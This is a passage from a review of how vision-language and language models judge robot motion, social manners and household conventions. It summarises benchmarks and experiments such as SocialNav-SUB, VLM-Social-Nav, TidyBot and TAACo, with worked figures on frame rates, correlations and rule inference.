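- A gallery showed screenshots of the robot moving, with one row for each path.

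The single image worked best. Scoring the paths separately did worse despite using more queries. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's scoring scale shifted between queries because it saw no other paths to compare each one with. Describing the scene first did not help. The gallery, the only format that showed the robot in motion, did little better than guessing, probably because each screenshot was small.

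With the single image, Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) chose correctly in 71.4% of the driving problems. It scored 74.4% on preferences about distance from objects and 63.9% on preferences about path style, such as straight or zigzag. On the arm problems, it scored 65.5% overall and 66.3% on distance, which implies about 64% on style. GPT-4o (2024) did worse on the driving problems but had the best score on style for the arm, 69.5%.

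The evidence that style is harder to judge than distance is weak. The driving set had only 36 style problems, so the margin of error on the 63.9% score is about 16 percentage points either way. On the much larger arm set, the gap nearly disappears. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because some problems offered only two paths, and guessing would get about half of those right.

The prompt stated the wish and the image showed every path, so the models' errors were failures to recognise the behaviour. The models often failed to identify the shortest or longest path, although an ordinary program can measure length exactly from the path's coordinates. They also sometimes chose a path that did not exist, answering "red" when no path was red, for example.

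Fine-tuning may fix part of this. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 98 examples and tested them on 28 problems, half about distance and half about style. Every model became more accurate on the distance problems, and a small Qwen model reached 75% overall (21 of 28), though a single answer changes that figure by 3.6 points. The training and test problems add up to 126, the size of the driving set, so the models were probably tested in homes they had been trained on. The experiment suggests that a VLM can learn to read this kind of picture from few examples, but it doesn't show that the skill would carry over to a new home.

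### What each kind of input can show

All of these wishes concerned the shape of a path or its distance from things, which a drawing can show. A drawn path alone does not show pace, smoothness or force. Judging pace takes at least two images and the time between them. For example, a spoon that moves 10 cm between frames half a second apart is travelling at 20 cm per second. A trail of dots can also show speed, but only if the dots mark equal intervals of time.

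Smoothness needs more frames. Engineers often measure it by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when a movement jolts. Estimating jerk takes at least four positions, $x_1$ to $x_4$, separated by equal intervals $\Delta t$:

$$j \approx \frac{x_4 - 3x_3 + 3x_2 - x_1}{(\Delta t)^3}$$

Because the formula divides by the cube of the time between frames, a high frame rate magnifies position errors, while a low one can miss short jolts. Suppose an image 512 pixels wide, the maximum Guan and colleagues allowed, covers one metre of the scene, so each pixel spans about 2 mm. If each position is off by about that much, independently of the others, the typical error in the jerk is $\sqrt{20} \times 2$ mm divided by $(\Delta t)^3$. At ten frames per second, that is about 9 m/s³, three times the peak jerk of a smooth 40 cm reach lasting two seconds. At two frames per second, the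 error falls to 0.07 m/s³, but a jolt that starts and ends between two frames does not show up. A VLM can't recover such a jolt either, even though it doesn't calculate jerk with this formula.

Sparse frames can also make a shaking spoon look steady. If the spoon trembles exactly four times a second and the teacher gets one frame per second, every frame shows the spoon at the same point in its cycle. Capturing that tremor reliably requires more than eight frames per second. For a ten-second attempt, the 30 frames that GPT-4V received would be about three per second, and Robometer's eight frames would be less than one per second. The automatic check on RoboReward's labels used one frame per second.

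A camera can record force only through its visible effects. The arm in the bread experiment could learn to squeeze less because the bread flattened visibly. With a rigid mug, a light grip and a crushing one look the same until something breaks. Guan and colleagues give the example of a robot that forces a cabinet open and damages the hinge without leaving a mark that anyone notices at the time. Liang and colleagues list contact force, grasp stability and compliance (how far something gives under pressure) among the things that Robometer can't detect until they have a visible effect. The pushing styles in TacStyle are therefore hard to judge from video alone.

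The table lists what information each input can carry in principle, based on the reasoning above. It does not measure how well a particular model uses the input.

| Input | Pace | Jolts and trembling | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One still image | No | No | Only if it leaves a mark |
| A path drawn on a still image | Only with timed dots | No | No |
| Eight frames from a video of any length | Only with the times added | Mostly no | Visible effects only |
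| One frame per second | Yes, on average | Mostly no | Visible effects only |
| Full video at a known frame rate | Yes | If large enough to see | Visible effects only |
| Readings from the arm's joints | Yes | Yes, if frequent enough | Not directly |
| A force sensor on the wrist | No | Those that change the force | Yes |

### Which limits could a better model remove?

A better model might avoid errors that a person could avoid with exactly the same input, such as invented events, misread paths and wrong explanations. But if a person can't tell from the same eight frames which attempt was faster, a better model has no extra information to judge by. It may guess from a clue such as splashed soup, though a fast, tidy attempt leaves no such clue.

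Some apparent failures of reasoning may come from images that are too small. When Wu and colleagues limited image size, the accuracy of two Qwen2.5-VL models rose roughly in line with the amount of image data they received, until it peaked. A designer who shrinks images to save money may conclude that a model can't judge motion when it could do so from a larger image.

Newer models are not always better at judging robots. Lee and colleagues measured each model's average error, in points on the five-point scale, across the 2,831 attempts in RoboReward's test set. Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) had an error of 0.89, better than the 0.99 of the older and much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. But GPT-5.2 (December 2025), also at 0.89, did worse than GPT-5 (August 2025), at 0.81, and the smaller GPT-5 mini, at 0.69. GPT-5 mini had helped to create and screen the labels, which may have lowered its measured error, although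 people verified the test set. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (2025), a model built for robotics, gave the top score to an attempt that left the drawer closed. These scores concern progress, so they can't show whether the same models would detect a rough movement, but they are a reason to test each new model on manner instead of assuming that it has improved.

More frames would help with judging pace and some kinds of roughness, but they take longer to process. Zhang and colleagues point out that large VLMs are too slow to consult at every step of a robot's control loop. A VLM teacher that labels finished attempts has more time, so it can use a longer video than a model that must react while the arm is moving.

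Other sensors are better suited to detecting force and fine trembling. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining images with data on touch, force and the robot's joint positions. Guan and colleagues propose checking each claimed event with a suitable specialised tool, such as a depth sensor, a microphone or the robot's own readings. PrefCLM already gives its language models states and actions instead of images. With such data, an ordinary program could calculate the spoon's speed, path length and pressure on the lip and pass the numbers to the teacher, which would still have to work out what speed this diner would call slow.

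## Does a model's sense of good manners match the comfort of the person beside the robot?

Even with exact figures for speed and distance, a VLM teacher still has to judge whether the robot behaved well towards the people around it. Social norms, such as not driving between two people who are talking, apply to a whole community, but comfort depends on what each person tolerates. A robot can follow every norm and still unnerve someone who dislikes having machines within a metre, while that person's flatmate doesn't mind the robot brushing past.

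A researcher can test whether a model knows a norm by comparing its answers with the average answers of many people. This shows little about any one person's comfort, because averaging removes the differences between people. Testing for comfort requires keeping each person's answers separate and checking whether the model can tell one person from another.

### GPT-4 and the average participant

Language models were already good at predicting average opinion about robots' manners in 2024, if someone described the scene in words. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) reran three studies with models in place of the original 186, 126 and 239 participants.

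Wachowiak and colleagues showed participants 16 videos of situations such as a robot making a mistake or violating a social norm. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the robot should apologise, explain its behaviour, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or continue without comment. The models received a written description of each video. The researchers compared the models' answers with the participants' using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the situations in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

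GPT-4 (2023) had an average correlation of 0.82 across the six responses, compared with 0.54 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's correlations ranged from 0.66 for continuing without comment to 0.94 for asking for help, but each is based on only 16 situations, so the differences between them are imprecise.

In another study, people judged behaviours, such as a robot nurse bringing a sick boy a big present, by how desirable, intentional and surprising they were. GPT-4's judgements had an average correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The correlation was still 0.81 when the researchers reworded the descriptions, so the model probably hadn't just memorised published results.

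The remaining study looked at behaviours that people judge differently depending on whether a robot or a human performs them. GPT-4's correlation with the size of that difference was 0.64 for intentionality, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise. The models tended to give the same score whether a robot or a human was acting. This is a problem when using a model to teach a robot, because the model may have learned about manners mostly from text about humans, and people don't always want the same behaviour from a robot.

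Wachowiak and colleagues also repeated the study of the 16 videos with a vision version of GPT-4 (February 2024), which is closer to a VLM teacher's job. The model received a transcript of the dialogue and one frame every three seconds, about eight per video. It described only half of the videos correctly, and its average correlation fell to 0.57. When the robot drove so close to people that they had to step aside, the model missed the violation. When the robot moved inefficiently, the model described only the robot's success. Missing information doesn't explain these errors, because the researchers had checked that a person could still understand each situation from the frames. A newer model might avoid them.

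The written version supports the optimists' claim that general knowledge can supply social norms, but it doesn't show that a model can identify what any individual participant wanted.

### What a correlation with averages hides

A rank correlation doesn't measure how high the ratings are. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 rated both describing what was happening and announcing the robot's next action about 1.8 points higher than people did. It gave a 4 to many situations that people rated between 1 and 3. A robot that followed these ratings would talk far too much, even though the model had put the situations in roughly the right order. A teacher with this bias might also choose a talkative attempt when most people would prefer a silent one.

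The averages also hide disagreement. Write person $i$'s rating of situation $s$ as

$$x_{is} = m_s + d_{is}$$

where $m_s$ is the average rating and $d_{is}$ is how far this person departs from it. If the departures are unrelated to the averages and to the model's answers, then the model's correlation with individual ratings is

$$\rho_{\text{individual}} = \rho_{\text{average}} \times \sqrt{\frac{V_m}{V_m + V_d}}$$

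where $V_m$ is the variance of the averages and $V_d$ the variance of the departures. Suppose that the situation accounts for half of the variance in ratings, roughly the share that distance had in the corridor experiment by Neggers and colleagues. A correlation of 0.83 with the averages then becomes 0.59 with individual ratings. Even a model that predicted every average perfectly would reach only 0.71. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.)

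The same thing happens with preference labels, since even a model that knows every average exactly can only side with the majority.

Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that a group of people gives a range of answers to a question, while their models gave only one. They suggest sampling several answers or giving the model different personas. Sampling could show that opinions vary, but not which opinion the person beside the robot holds.

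### How much people agree about a crowded walkway

In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models agree with people and how often people agree with one another. They chose 60 difficult scenes that remotely driven robots had recorded on a university campus, with an average of between six and seven people in each. Each scene is ten frames spanning 2.5 seconds. A tracking program numbered the people in the images and added an overhead map of their positions.

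The benchmark has 4,968 multiple-choice questions. Spatial questions are about where people are, spatiotemporal questions about how they and the robot move, and social questions about whether and how they react to each other. The researchers recruited 153 people in the United States, and at least five answered the questions for each scene. The models received nearly the same images and instructions as the participants.

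The main score is the share of people who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over all questions. If three of five people say the robot should yield and two say it should avoid the person, "yield" scores 0.6 and "avoid" scores 0.4. A model that gives one answer per question can score at most 0.74, the average score of the most common human answer. This is the same ceiling on a generic teacher described earlier, here measured with real people.

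| Source of the answers | All questions | Social questions | What the robot should do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Average individual person | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Simple hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| o4-mini (2025) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 (2024) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
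| LLaVA-NeXT-Video (2024) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The last column covers one of the social questions, whether the robot should avoid, overtake, follow, yield to or not consider a particular person. The hand-written rules give "avoid" if the person is in the robot's path to its goal and "not consider" otherwise. These rules outscored every model, so a high score doesn't require much understanding of manners.

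Part of the reason is that the robot can ignore most people in a crowd. When Munje and colleagues asked what the robot was already doing about each person, o4-mini answered "not considering" 84% of the time and was rarely far off. It answered "yielding to" only 3% of the time, and in 57% of those cases no human had given that answer. The model can therefore score well on average while judging poorly in the few cases where courtesy matters.

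Some of the disagreement among people must come from misread images or careless answers rather than differences in taste. While 70% of people agreed with the most common answer about what the robot should do, only 64% did about where a person was at the start of the clip, which is a question of fact. The scores can't separate the two sources of disagreement. The annotators also watched on a screen, so their answers don't show how they would have felt beside the robot.

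Munje and colleagues report a second score that divides a model's agreement on each question by the share of people who chose the most common answer. In the example above, "yield" scores 1 and "avoid" scores 0.67. o4-mini's score on what the robot should do next rises from 0.62 to 0.87. This is a sensible test of whether a model knows a norm, since it doesn't penalise the model when people disagree. But an answer that two out of five people didn't choose still gets full marks, so it is the wrong score for measuring personal comfort.

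Better perception would help a model match the norm for how a robot should behave. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 the most common human answers about positions and movements, its agreement with people on what the robot should do rose from 0.60 to 0.65, halfway to the ceiling of 0.70. Even at that ceiling, the model would not match 30% of the human answers.

### Danger levels from a single image

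Distance seems like an easier thing to judge than courtesy, but small models struggle with it too. Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, labelled 1,243 images from a robot's camera with four levels of danger. They based the levels on the zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall proposed for the space around a person:

- High (222 images) means that someone is so close that a collision or discomfort is unavoidable unless the robot acts at once.
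- Moderate (407 images) means that someone is close enough for the robot to need to adjust its path.
- Low (299 images) means that someone is present at a safe distance.
- Minimum (315 images) means that there is no risk from closeness.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3.5-4B and SmolVLM2-2.2B (all 2025), which are small enough to run locally. Their main measure was an F1 score that gives common levels more weight. Averaged over three prompts, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.24, with or without fine-tuning on 200 extra images, while random guessing scored 0.25. The models' average accuracy was at most 30%, whereas always answering "moderate" would get about 33% if the test images have the same mix of levels as the full set.

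Without fine-tuning, Qwen identified about 40% of the high-danger images, while the other two models identified less than 3%. With a longer prompt and some fine-tuning, Qwen identified 79%, but it also mislabeled many other images as high-danger. The 79% figure on its own is weak evidence of judgment, because a program that labeled every image high-danger would identify 100%.

Rudas and Kuzmenko also asked the models to draw a box around the relevant person. The boxes overlapped with the person's true position about as much when the model got the danger level wrong (0.215, where 1 is a perfect overlap) as when it got the level right (0.204). A correct level therefore doesn't show that the model had located the person who made the scene dangerous.

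These results may not apply to larger models, which Rudas and Kuzmenko suggest testing next. But even with a better model, the labels would still reflect distance rather than comfort. The researchers assigned them by eye, without exact distances and without asking the people in the images how they felt. Two people at the same distance get the same label even if one is relaxed and the other alarmed. A perfect score would show that a model can apply Hall's zones, which describe people in general.

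### From a model's advice to a robot's movement

Some researchers use a VLM's sense of manners to steer a robot directly. In *VLM-Social-Nav* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a fast detection program checks the camera images for people, gestures and doors. When it finds one, the system sends GPT-4V (2023) the image, the robot's heading and speed, and a short list of etiquette rules, such as moving to the right when passing someone. GPT-4V returns a direction and a change of speed, such as "right" and "slow down".

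A program converts the reply into a target speed $v_h$ and a target turning rate $\omega_h$. The motion planner then considers the movements that the robot could make next. Each has a speed $v$ and a turning rate $\omega$, and its social cost is its distance from the advice:

$$C_{\text{social}} = w_l\,|v - v_h| + w_a\,|\omega - \omega_h|$$

The planner adds this to the costs of straying from the goal and coming near obstacles, and picks the movement with the lowest total:

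$$C = \alpha\, C_{\text{goal}} + \beta\, C_{\text{obst}} + \gamma\, C_{\text{social}}$$

Suppose the robot is going straight at 0.28 m/s and the advice translates into moving at 0.18 m/s while turning right at 0.3 radians per second. If $w_l$ and $w_a$ are both 1, continuing straight has a social cost of 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, and following the advice has a social cost of 0. If the other two terms add up to 0.5 for going straight and 0.7 for turning, the robot follows the advice only when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. An engineer sets $\gamma$, so everyone gets the same balance between courtesy and delay. A nervous visitor and someone waiting for their medicine might want different balances.

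GPT-4V took about three seconds to reply. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 m/s and a robot approaching at 0.28 m/s get about 5 metres closer, so in a home its advice may come too late.

Song, Liang and colleagues give detailed results from real-world trials in an earlier version of the work, *Socially Aware Robot Navigation through Scoring Using Vision-Language Models*. The table compares the planner with and without the VLM's advice, over 15 runs in each situation. The participants' score is their average agreement, on a five-level scale, with favourable statements about the robot.

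| Situation | Success, without and with advice | Collisions, without and with advice | Participants' score, without and with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting head-on | 100%, 100% | 27%, 7% | 3.99, 4.31 |
| Meeting head-on, person signals "stop" | 0%, 100% | 20%, 0% | 3.38, 4.28 |
| Crossing paths | 93%, 100% | 13%, 0% | 3.57, 4.35 |
| Narrow doorway | 100%, 100% | 33%, 7% | 3.59, 4.04 |

Collisions fell substantially, from 14 in 60 runs to 2, counting cases where a researcher had to step in. The headline improvement of 36.37% in success is less informative, because almost all of it comes from the stop signal. Success there meant reacting to the gesture, and the planner without the VLM relied on a laser scanner, which couldn't recognise gestures. The later version gives smaller headline gains of at least 27.38% in success and 19.05% in collisions.

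These trials come closer to measuring comfort than the other experiments, because people walked past the robot and then described the encounter. But only five people took part in each situation. The score also mixes comfort with rule-following, because it averages responses to statements about a "safe and comfortable distance" with responses about whether the robot slowed down or moved aside. The average doesn't show whether one participant was consistently uneasy. Song and colleagues believe GPT-4V navigates well without the etiquette rules, but they report no trial without them, so the results show only that a VLM can apply a norm someone has written down.

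*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller VLM, fine-tuned to pick the most considerate of the collision-free paths that a geometric planner proposes. Across four kinds of situation, the robot spent less time inside people's personal space than the systems it was compared with, and it never entered a social zone, such as the space between people interacting. Measuring time in personal space requires a researcher to decide where that space ends. If the boundary is the same for everyone, the measure can't detect when someone needs more room.

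### Norms that change from place to place

A model can also apply the wrong community's norm. In *ACME*, Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 43.5 hours of overhead pedestrian tracking as part of a project covering eight sites in five countries. When two moving pedestrians came within four metres of each other, they tended to pass on the side on which people drive in their country. People mostly passed on the right in Germany and the United States and tended to pass on the left in Japan and Singapore, though the preference for the left was less clear in narrow corridors.

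A designer can deal with this sort of variation without knowing anything about individuals. Song and colleagues point out that, in a country where people walk on the left, the designer can simply change "right" to "left" in the prompt.

Distance is harder to set by country. Marpally and colleagues found that the space people kept in front of them in open areas was similar across sites, while the space at their sides shrank in corridors. They caution that the differences in side space may not be cultural, since corridor widths varied. Seven of the eight sites were university campuses and the other was a science museum, so the data may not represent each country well.

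The recordings also show only what people did, which may differ from what they liked. Someone who squeezes past a stranger in a corridor may have had no other way through. A national average still hides differences between individuals. Marpally and colleagues cite a large earlier study in which preferred distances varied with age and gender as well as country.

### When a shared norm is a good default

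Following a shared norm is often the best a robot can do with strangers. A delivery robot meets a passer-by for a few seconds, has no information about them, and can't stop everyone to ask what they prefer. Some norms also work because everyone follows them. If people expect robots to keep right, keeping right helps even someone who would rather pass on the left, because they know where the robot will go. A robot that guessed each stranger's preference would be harder to predict.

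A designer can choose a default distance that satisfies nearly everyone, rather than just the average person, because few passers-by mind a robot leaving them too much room. Based on the earlier stop-distance figures for people approaching each other, a gap of 95 cm would be enough for about 90% of people. But Marpally and colleagues note that a robot that always keeps a fixed minimum distance may freeze when there are too many people around it.

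Caution is a worse default for someone who uses the robot every day. A diner can find a spoon too slow as well as too fast, so a more cautious setting satisfies some people and annoys others. Space at home is also limited. In a hallway 120 cm wide, a robot 40 cm across and a person 50 cm across have at most 30 cm between them. The robot can't stay 95 cm away from someone passing it there, so it needs information about which residents are happy to squeeze past and which would prefer it to wait outside the hallway.

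## Can a model work out the conventions of one household?

A household robot also has to know conventions such as which shelf the mugs go on. These are usually easy to put into words and, like the right place for the diner's bowl, easy to check from one photograph. However, they are more arbitrary than preferences about pace or distance. A model can use general knowledge to estimate a sensible gap to leave when passing a stranger, but that knowledge gives it only a first guess about whether this family keeps its mugs by the kettle or in a cabinet.

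Residents could state every rule themselves, but the list would be long. Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, interviewed five older adults about help with chores and calculated that stating their wishes explicitly would take 76.5 rules for every 100 situations. Researchers have therefore tried to infer the rules from a few examples.

Common sense is also only one of the reasons people have for putting things where they do. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rate statements about their reasons. The answers supported four distinct reasons: the item fits the space, it is within easy reach, it is near things used for the same task, and it is where most people would expect it. A planning program then scores an arrangement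 $X$ for user $k$ as

$$R(X) = \sum_{m=1}^{4} w_m^{(k)} f_m(X)$$

where $f_m$ measures how well the arrangement serves reason $m$, and $w_m^{(k)}$ is how much this user cares about it. Suppose that mugs by the kettle score 0.9 for easy reach and 0.5 for common sense, while mugs in the cabinet score 0.4 and 0.9. Someone who weights the two reasons 0.8 and 0.2 should get the kettle (0.82 against 0.50), and someone with the opposite weights should get the cabinet (0.80 against 0.58). In this planner, a language model supplies the common-sense score. It doesn't know the weights, or how often anyone uses the mugs.

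### From a few placements to a rule

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) introduced the current approach. A person types a few example placements, and a language model summarises them as a rule, then uses the rule to decide where new objects go. The main model was text-davinci-003 (2022), a version of GPT-3 that accepted only text.

In one of their examples, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The model concluded that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. In a hypothetical second home with the same clothes, but with the yellow shirt in the closet, the natural summary would be that socks go in the drawer and shirts in the closet.

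| New item | First home | Second home |
|---|---|---|
| Black socks | Closet | Drawer |
| White shirt | Drawer | Closet |
| Navy socks | Closet | Drawer |
| Beige shirt | Drawer | Closet |

The two homes differ over where one yellow shirt goes, but their rules lead to different placements for all four new items. When Wu and colleagues gave the model no examples, it put every item where it belonged under the second home's rules. Those are reasonable places for socks and shirts, but they are all wrong for the first home.

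The benchmark has 96 such scenarios, spread evenly over living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five places to put things, with two example objects and two new objects for each place. Across all the scenarios, there are 672 new objects. Some scenarios sort objects by category, others by an attribute like material, and others by function, such as separating winter clothes from summer clothes.

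| What the model received | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| No examples | 45.6% |
| Examples, with no summary step | 78.5% |
| Examples, which it summarised first | 91.2% |
| A summary that a person wrote | 97.5% |

Random guessing would put between 29% and 35% of the objects in the right place, given the number of places. Relying on common sense did better, but still left more than half of the objects in the wrong place. Without the summary step, the model tended to choose places that were sensible in general but inconsistent with the examples. For example, it put the socks back in the drawer in the first home.

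These models are old, and a newer one might write summaries as good as a person's. A newer model is less likely to do much better without examples, because the benchmark deliberately includes people who sort things differently. PaLM 540B (2022), the best of the four models when relying on common sense alone, reached only 49.6%.

The researchers created the scenarios around clear sorting criteria, so they are more orderly than most homes. They also asked 40 people to compare the language model's placements with those of a program that matched object names by similarity. People preferred the language model's placements 46.9% of the time and the other program's 19.1%, and otherwise had no preference. But they were judging which placements fitted someone else's examples, so this doesn't show that the method would satisfy them in their own homes.

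The researchers then gave the rules to a wheeled robot with an arm. In eight real-world scenarios, each run three times, it put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The language model chose the right place for every object the camera found, and the right way to handle it. The errors came from finding objects (92.5% successful), recognising their category (95.5%) and handling them (96.2%).

A short rule also made recognition easier. The image model CLIP (2021) was right 95.5% of the time when choosing among the rule's categories, such as light and dark clothing, compared with 70.7% when choosing among the names of all the objects in the scenario.

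The method can also cover a little of how the robot moves. From four examples, the language model inferred that the robot should place shirts gently and toss socks, though it was only choosing between two ready-made movements. A preferred speed or curve of motion is harder to convey by listing examples, so researchers more often learn it from comparisons.

### When the examples fit two rules

The first home's four examples also fit another rule, that dark shirts go in the closet and everything else goes in the drawer. This rule and the colour rule agree about white and beige shirts but disagree about black and navy socks, and the examples include no dark socks.

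Call the colour rule $R_1$, the dark-shirt rule $R_2$ and the examples $D$. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \times \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

Both rules predict the examples perfectly, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds after seeing the examples are the same as before. If colour rules are three times as common as dark-shirt rules, a well-calibrated model should be 75% confident in the colour rule, and another white shirt in the drawer should not change that. A better model can estimate more accurately which rule is more common, but it can't tell from these examples which one this home follows. Seeing where the household puts one pair of black socks would distinguish the two rules.

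The robot could ask where the black socks go, provided the model can detect its own uncertainty. Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues (2026) observe in *CLARA* that large VLMs tend to be overconfident when interpreting requests such as "organize the desk". Their system asks the user targeted questions about the arrangement, then generates a picture of the tidied scene.

Another option is to train a small model on one user's past arrangements and consult a large language model only when the small one is unsure, as Collin and Ayub (2026) do in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*. This saves money and keeps more data at home. It wouldn't resolve the case of the black socks, though, because the larger model has no independent knowledge of the household.

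Collin and Ayub also point out that some objects should stay where they are. A person may leave things in view because they would forget anything in a cupboard, so a robot that tidies them away makes that person's life harder. Of the ten organising styles in their benchmark, the "exclusionist" style requires the robot to leave unplaced 72% of the objects it considers, compared with 3% under "cluttercore", which favours dense displays. A robot that assumes every object needs a place would do well in a cluttercore home but badly in an exclusionist one.

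The researchers report what they call initial evidence that the method beats earlier ones based on language models. But a language model generated the arrangements in the new benchmark, and nobody checked them against real people's habits. The researchers also randomly removed 60% of the objects that this model had left unplaced, so the benchmark can't measure how often real people want things left alone.

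### Which chores to leave to the person

Households also have conventions about who does what. Patel and Chernova built TAACo, a system that predicts whether a robot should do a chore now, do it later, remind the user or do nothing. Their five interviewees, aged 65 to 85, each discussed 74 to 85 chores. The interviewees had low agreement with one another, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

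TAACo divides the work between general knowledge and personal feedback:

1. GPT-4 (2023) rates each part of the chore, such as the action or an object, on concepts such as noisy, fragile or mundane.
2. A small neural network, trained only on this user's past answers and reasons, learns which concepts matter to them and predicts the answer for a new chore.

If a user refuses help with pasta because they are particular about food, the network can infer that they would also rather cook their own omelette. Users can add new concepts in their own words.

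The researchers compared TAACo with GPT-4 alone, which received the same past answers and explanations in its prompt. With little feedback, the two were about equally accurate, because GPT-4 is good at guessing common preferences. With 40 answers, TAACo reached 71%. Its reported advantage of 16% appears to be relative, which would put GPT-4 at about 61%. A program that turned the user's explanations into explicit rules got 46%, and most of its correct answers came from its default of doing the chore now.

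TAACo's errors were mostly chores it skipped, while GPT-4's were mostly chores it did that the user wanted left alone, which is more intrusive. TAACo made that more intrusive error 9% of the time.

Several mistakes show how shared common sense can misread one person:

- GPT-4 alone classed making a smoothie as food preparation and would have done it, but the user enjoyed making food.
- Within TAACo, GPT-4 rated a pot as something that involves an open flame. The system therefore decided never to put the pots away, when the user only wanted it to wait until they were awake.
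- One user trusted the robot to mix cake batter, while another refused because they were particular about cooking. GPT-4 gives one score for how well "particular about food" applies to mixing batter, and that score can't suit both of them.

When the researchers corrected GPT-4's ratings using the users' own explanations, accuracy rose to 89%. This is an upper bound, because those explanations covered the same chores the system then had to predict. In other cases, the training data lacked the necessary information. For example, one interviewee wanted the robot never to handle their pet, but the system had not been trained on any answers about grooming it.

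Five people are too few to show how often such errors would happen. A 2026 model might make better use of 40 answers, but it would still have to learn what each person means by being particular.

### Examples from images, and whose cup it is

A robot would be easier to use if nobody had to type the examples. In *Visual Preference Inference*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to infer the rule from pictures. A user clicks on an object and on the spot where a robot arm should put it, and a camera photographs the table after each move. GPT-4V (2023) describes what changed from each picture to the next, then uses the descriptions and the pictures to choose among nine possible preferences, such as grouping objects by colour or lining them up horizontally.

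In one demonstration, the arm puts a red drink beside an apple, a yellow drink beside a lemon and an orange drink beside an orange. The rule could be to match colours, or just to put a drink beside each piece of fruit. Under the second rule, random pairing would match all three colours only one time in six, so the colour rule is six times as likely to produce these pairings. Unlike the sock examples, these help to tell the two rules apart.

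With simulated shapes, GPT-4V identified a preference for grouping by colour every time when it used the descriptions, and 20% of the time without them. For preferences about which part of the table to use, the descriptions lowered its accuracy from 85% to 65%. On a real table with fruit, snacks and drinks, it identified layout preferences in four of six trials with the descriptions and one of six without. For preferences about the objects' properties, it was right in four of six trials with the descriptions and two of six without.

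These samples are tiny, and choosing from a list is easier than discovering a rule. Lee and colleagues also found that the method depended on the camera angle, since a cylindrical drink can look round from above. Misjudging an object's shape in this way can produce the wrong rule even if the reasoning is sound.

Other conventions depend on whose object it is, as when one resident's cup belongs on the desk and the others in the cupboard. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) had a robot identify a personal object from about five photographs. A program finds every object of the right category that the robot can see, such as every cup, and matches each photograph to the most similar one. It tints the object with the most matches, tracks it as the arm moves, and replaces "my cup" in the instruction with a phrase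 that names the tint, such as "the red cup". The model that controls the robot, π0.5 (2025), needs no retraining.

On a real table with the right object and two lookalikes, the arm selected the right one 80.0% of the time. When it received only the words "my cup", it did so 30.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. With detailed verbal descriptions or a specially trained word for the object, it reached only 40% to 45%. When the arm also had to pick up the object and put it somewhere, its success rate fell to 58.8%, compared with 18.8% with only the words. In about half of the real-world failures, the cameras had highlighted different objects. In the rest, the highlight was correct but the arm still failed.

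A VLM teacher could use the same tinted images to compare two attempts, but the researchers tested only a model that controls a robot. Rewording the prompt would be a poor substitute because words often can't distinguish two similar cups.

### Routines that change and come back

A rule that fits a household may stop fitting for a while and then fit again. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates homes in which a resident falls ill for ten days, recovers and later falls ill again. During the illness, a glass that is usually in the kitchen tends to be on the nightstand. The robot can look in up to three rooms to find an object, and nobody tells it that anyone is ill.

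The researchers compared several kinds of memory. The simplest, with no language model, lists every room where the robot has seen an object and checks the most recent first. In the others, Qwen3.8-27B (2026) chooses the room using the raw history of sightings, written notes that it revises each night, or both. The table's second column covers all questions in ten homes. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell on the first day of each illness, for objects that changed rooms in three other simulated homes.

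| Memory | First room correct | Fall, first illness | Fall, second illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of rooms, no language model | 82.1% | 59 | 31 |
| Sightings only | 85.2% | 47 | 25 |
| Sightings and notes | 85.6% | 57 | 29 |
| Notes only | 77.0% | 51 | 48 |

The robot coped better with the second illness at least partly because it had kept its sightings from the first. When the researchers deleted those sightings, the simple list lost all of its improvement and the other two methods lost part of theirs. The results for the second illness come from 4 to 11 questions per home, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

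The notes failed because they left out the cause. A week after the first illness, 426 of the language model's notes placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness. Most gave a time of day or "always" as the condition, and none mentioned illness. In eight further runs, the researchers told the model that a resident was ill and staying at home. The next day, it predicted the correct room in 47 of 59 questions, but in seven of the runs it dropped the explanation in a later update. In one of those runs, it did so after seeing the resident in the office once, although it recorded in the same update that his glass was on the nightstand.

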